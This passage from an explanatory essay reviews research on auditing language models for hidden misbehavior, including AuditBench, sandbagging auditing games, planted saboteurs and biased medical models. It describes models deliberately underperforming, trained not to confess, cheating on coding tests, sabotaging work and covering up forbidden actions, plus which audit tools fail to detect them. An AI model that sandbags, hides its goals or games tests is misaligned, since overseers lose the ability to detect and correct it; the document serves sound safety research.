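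The most effective method was to train a model on one correct example of a test, which removed the underperformance on that test without requiring any understanding of the model. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, where Taylor and colleagues later found that it raised the score by about 35 percentage points. It also raised some harmless models' scores, including Baobab's by 10 points on science questions, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. A developer could use this method to remove deliberate underperformance without learning whether there had been any.

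After the game, the researchers also looked at features from a sparse autoencoder. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak had suspicious labels, about hedging, refusals and programming errors. But in the ordinary Llama model both were made from, the most active feature on the tests was labeled as explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request, even though the model had refused nothing. An auditor relying on the labels might have accused the wrong model. Taylor and colleagues remained divided on whether the autoencoder would have helped.

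One blue team auditing five models is too small a sample to establish how often audits succeed. The red team had also built these models to fool auditors. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team identified one of the two underperforming models and raised no false alarms.

### 56 models and an AI investigator

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the model with the hidden objective to an AI investigator, which also uncovered the objective. In another example, the investigator used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

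AuditBench extends this approach to 14 planted behaviors. One model always flatters the user, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior by training on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). This second stage was necessary because, according to their March 2026 summary, models trained on documents had admitted their behavior in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%.

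The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it named ten possible behaviors, and another language model judged whether any of them was the planted one. The team ran each set-up 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

| Extra tool | Planted behavior found |
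|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, so it may reveal things it has learned not to say in a chat. The batch version adds a helper model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the helper, text completion did no better than chat alone. A grade for "text completion" would therefore depend on whether the tool included the helper.

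Honesty steering is a white-box tool that adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations. The other four white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, steering toward confession, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer's activations as if they were the model's final prediction) and activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. On average, the five tools changed the success rate as follows:

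| Planted through | Training against confession | Change compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These changes almost exactly cancel out, partly because of honesty steering. The other four white-box tools averaged about 39% across all the models, roughly three percentage points better than chat alone.

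Even the gain of 6.7 points depends a lot on one behavior, a bias against AI regulation. With 16 runs for each of five tools on each of 14 models, there were 1,120 runs, so 6.7 points is about 75 extra successes. Activation oracles and the sparse autoencoder produced 20 of these on the regulation model alone. With other behaviors, the average gain could easily have been higher or lower.

The best tool's lead also depends on the mix of models. That tool, batch text completion, found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviors in the two groups trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have found only about 31% in the models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and trained more strongly not to confess, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group is most like a real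 model that has learned to hide something.

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so a chart that ranks kinds of model would give them all the same grade. Yet the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the models were trained, even though the planted behaviors were the same.

AuditBench's success rate is generous because the investigator gets ten guesses, all of which a real auditor would have to follow up. An investigator might also guess some behaviors, such as flattery, without any evidence, and none of the 13 set-ups measured how often that would work. Since every model has a planted behavior, there is no false-alarm rate, so one can't calculate a monitoring score like OpenAI's, which requires both a success rate and a false-alarm rate.

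### From evidence to the right guess

Running the investigator is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also scored tools without it, in two ways. In the first, a language model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses. In the second, a judge who already knows the planted behavior checks each piece of output for strong evidence of it, and a tool passes on a given model if at least 10% of the pieces contain such evidence. Both methods grade explanations, and comparing the grades with success in audits is about as direct a test as anyone has made of whether such grades predict detection.

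Tools that scored well on their own often failed to improve the investigator's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. For example, they used the strong-evidence test to help choose how strongly to steer models toward honesty and toward confession. Steering toward confession became one of the two best white-box tools, but steering toward honesty had the lowest success rate of any tool. They also used the test to tune the filters for the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, neither of which helped much in any group of models. A correlation would summarize the relationship better than examples, but with scores for only ten techniques, it would have to be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant.

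A tool could pass and still be of little help to an investigator. Suppose it returns 50 pieces of output, five of which concern the planted behavior. The judge knows what to look for and passes the tool, but the investigator has to pick out those five without knowing which topic matters.

The investigator never called the basic version of text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Even if the tool had revealed the behavior in every run that used it, and the other runs had matched the 35.5% success rate of chat alone, the overall rate could only have reached 1/3 + 2/3 × 35.5% = 57%. The batch version solved much of this problem by having a helper model choose the prompts.

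Other tools distracted the investigator. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time. Summaries of automated test conversations were also distracting. Investigators who read them questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, they recognized a model that defers to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But they recognized a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. So even for a single investigator, which of these two set-ups works better depends on the planted behavior.

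The sparse autoencoder helped the investigator find a model's bias against AI regulation, but other tools helped more. The model behaves normally until someone discusses specific legislation. For the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the investigator identified the bias in one of 16 runs using chat alone. With the autoencoder, the investigator saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the bias in eight of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two batch tools.

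Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the right answers only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the cheating. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating. The feature labels were good enough that the autoencoder would do well on a benchmark of label accuracy, but the investigator still lacked the right hypothesis.

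AuditBench used only one autoencoder, which Goodfire had made for the original Llama model, so its results can't show whether an autoencoder with better benchmark scores would have led to more detections. The autoencoder may also have missed features that appeared only when the behaviors were planted.

### Saboteurs, biased doctors and hidden rules

In January 2026, Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on five models (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three of the models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left two harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly without white-box tools.

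The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but the averages didn't reveal these cases, partly because the harmless models also behaved oddly at times. If 20 of 2,100 conversations scored 10 for sabotage and the rest averaged 2, the overall average would rise only from 2.00 to 2.08. The auditor found the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. However, Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained these models to hide, so we can't tell from this result how the audit would do against a model that tries to.

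In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in medical models. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models and received a score from 1 to 5 for how well it described each bias. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, while honesty steering lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21.

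The more often a model's chain of thought openly used the bias, the better the auditor did with black-box tools alone (correlation 0.79). This fits the view that a system should be graded by what a monitor can read, but it also means the easy cases were those in which the model wrote down what it was doing.

*Pando* (2026) tests white-box and black-box methods on models that use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some of the models explain their decisions faithfully, some misleadingly and some not at all. Both kinds of method work from the same set of questions and answers. When the explanations were faithful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. Comparing a white-box tool with a weak set of prompts can therefore make the tool look more useful than it is.

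The training used to plant a behavior can also make prompting less effective. Wang and colleagues found that some of *Pando*'s models had learned to answer with a single word and could no longer explain anything, even when asked. When they planted the same rules by a gentler method, the models chatted more normally, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. In the medical models, such effects varied in direction. Models with the racial bias that had kept more medical knowledge produced more relevant words in another white-box readout, while models with the gender bias that had kept more of their ability to chat produced fewer. Auditing games therefore partly measure the side effects of planting the behavior.

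### How far planted behaviors resemble real ones

Researchers plant behaviors with narrow training on one topic, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than a model whose misbehavior emerged gradually in ordinary training. Training can also leave traces unrelated to the planted behavior. In an early version of AuditBench, an error in the training data taught many models to write the user's next message, and the team had to retrain them and repeat the experiments.

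But real misbehavior might be easier to find if a model has to reason about it in writing. The red team in the sandbagging game trained underperformance directly into its models, so the models didn't need to plan it in their chains of thought. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the gains from tools in auditing games carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

The choice of investigator also matters. A more capable model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might call tools more often and form better hypotheses, which would narrow the gap between evidence and detection. It might also learn more from chat alone, so the ranking of the tools could change in either direction. All of these games used language models, so they don't show how auditing the invoice agent compares with auditing the bank's tree or the factory's classifier.

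### Why Anthropic still wants white-box tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly toward fully understanding neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes the team's shift toward research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

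One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this trend continues, black-box tools could lose the advantage they had in AuditBench. But AuditBench gives little reason to expect white-box tools to replace them, because white-box tools lowered the success rate on the models most strongly trained not to confess. Lindsey argues that the risk of written reasoning revealing less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring.

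Another reason is that models have misbehaved in real use, including by attacking people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. The team now investigates such incidents to find out what the model was "thinking" and what led it to act. White-box tools may be more useful for this than for a general audit. An investigator who already knows that the invoice agent paid a fraudster can look at the activations just before that payment instead of guessing which fault to look for.
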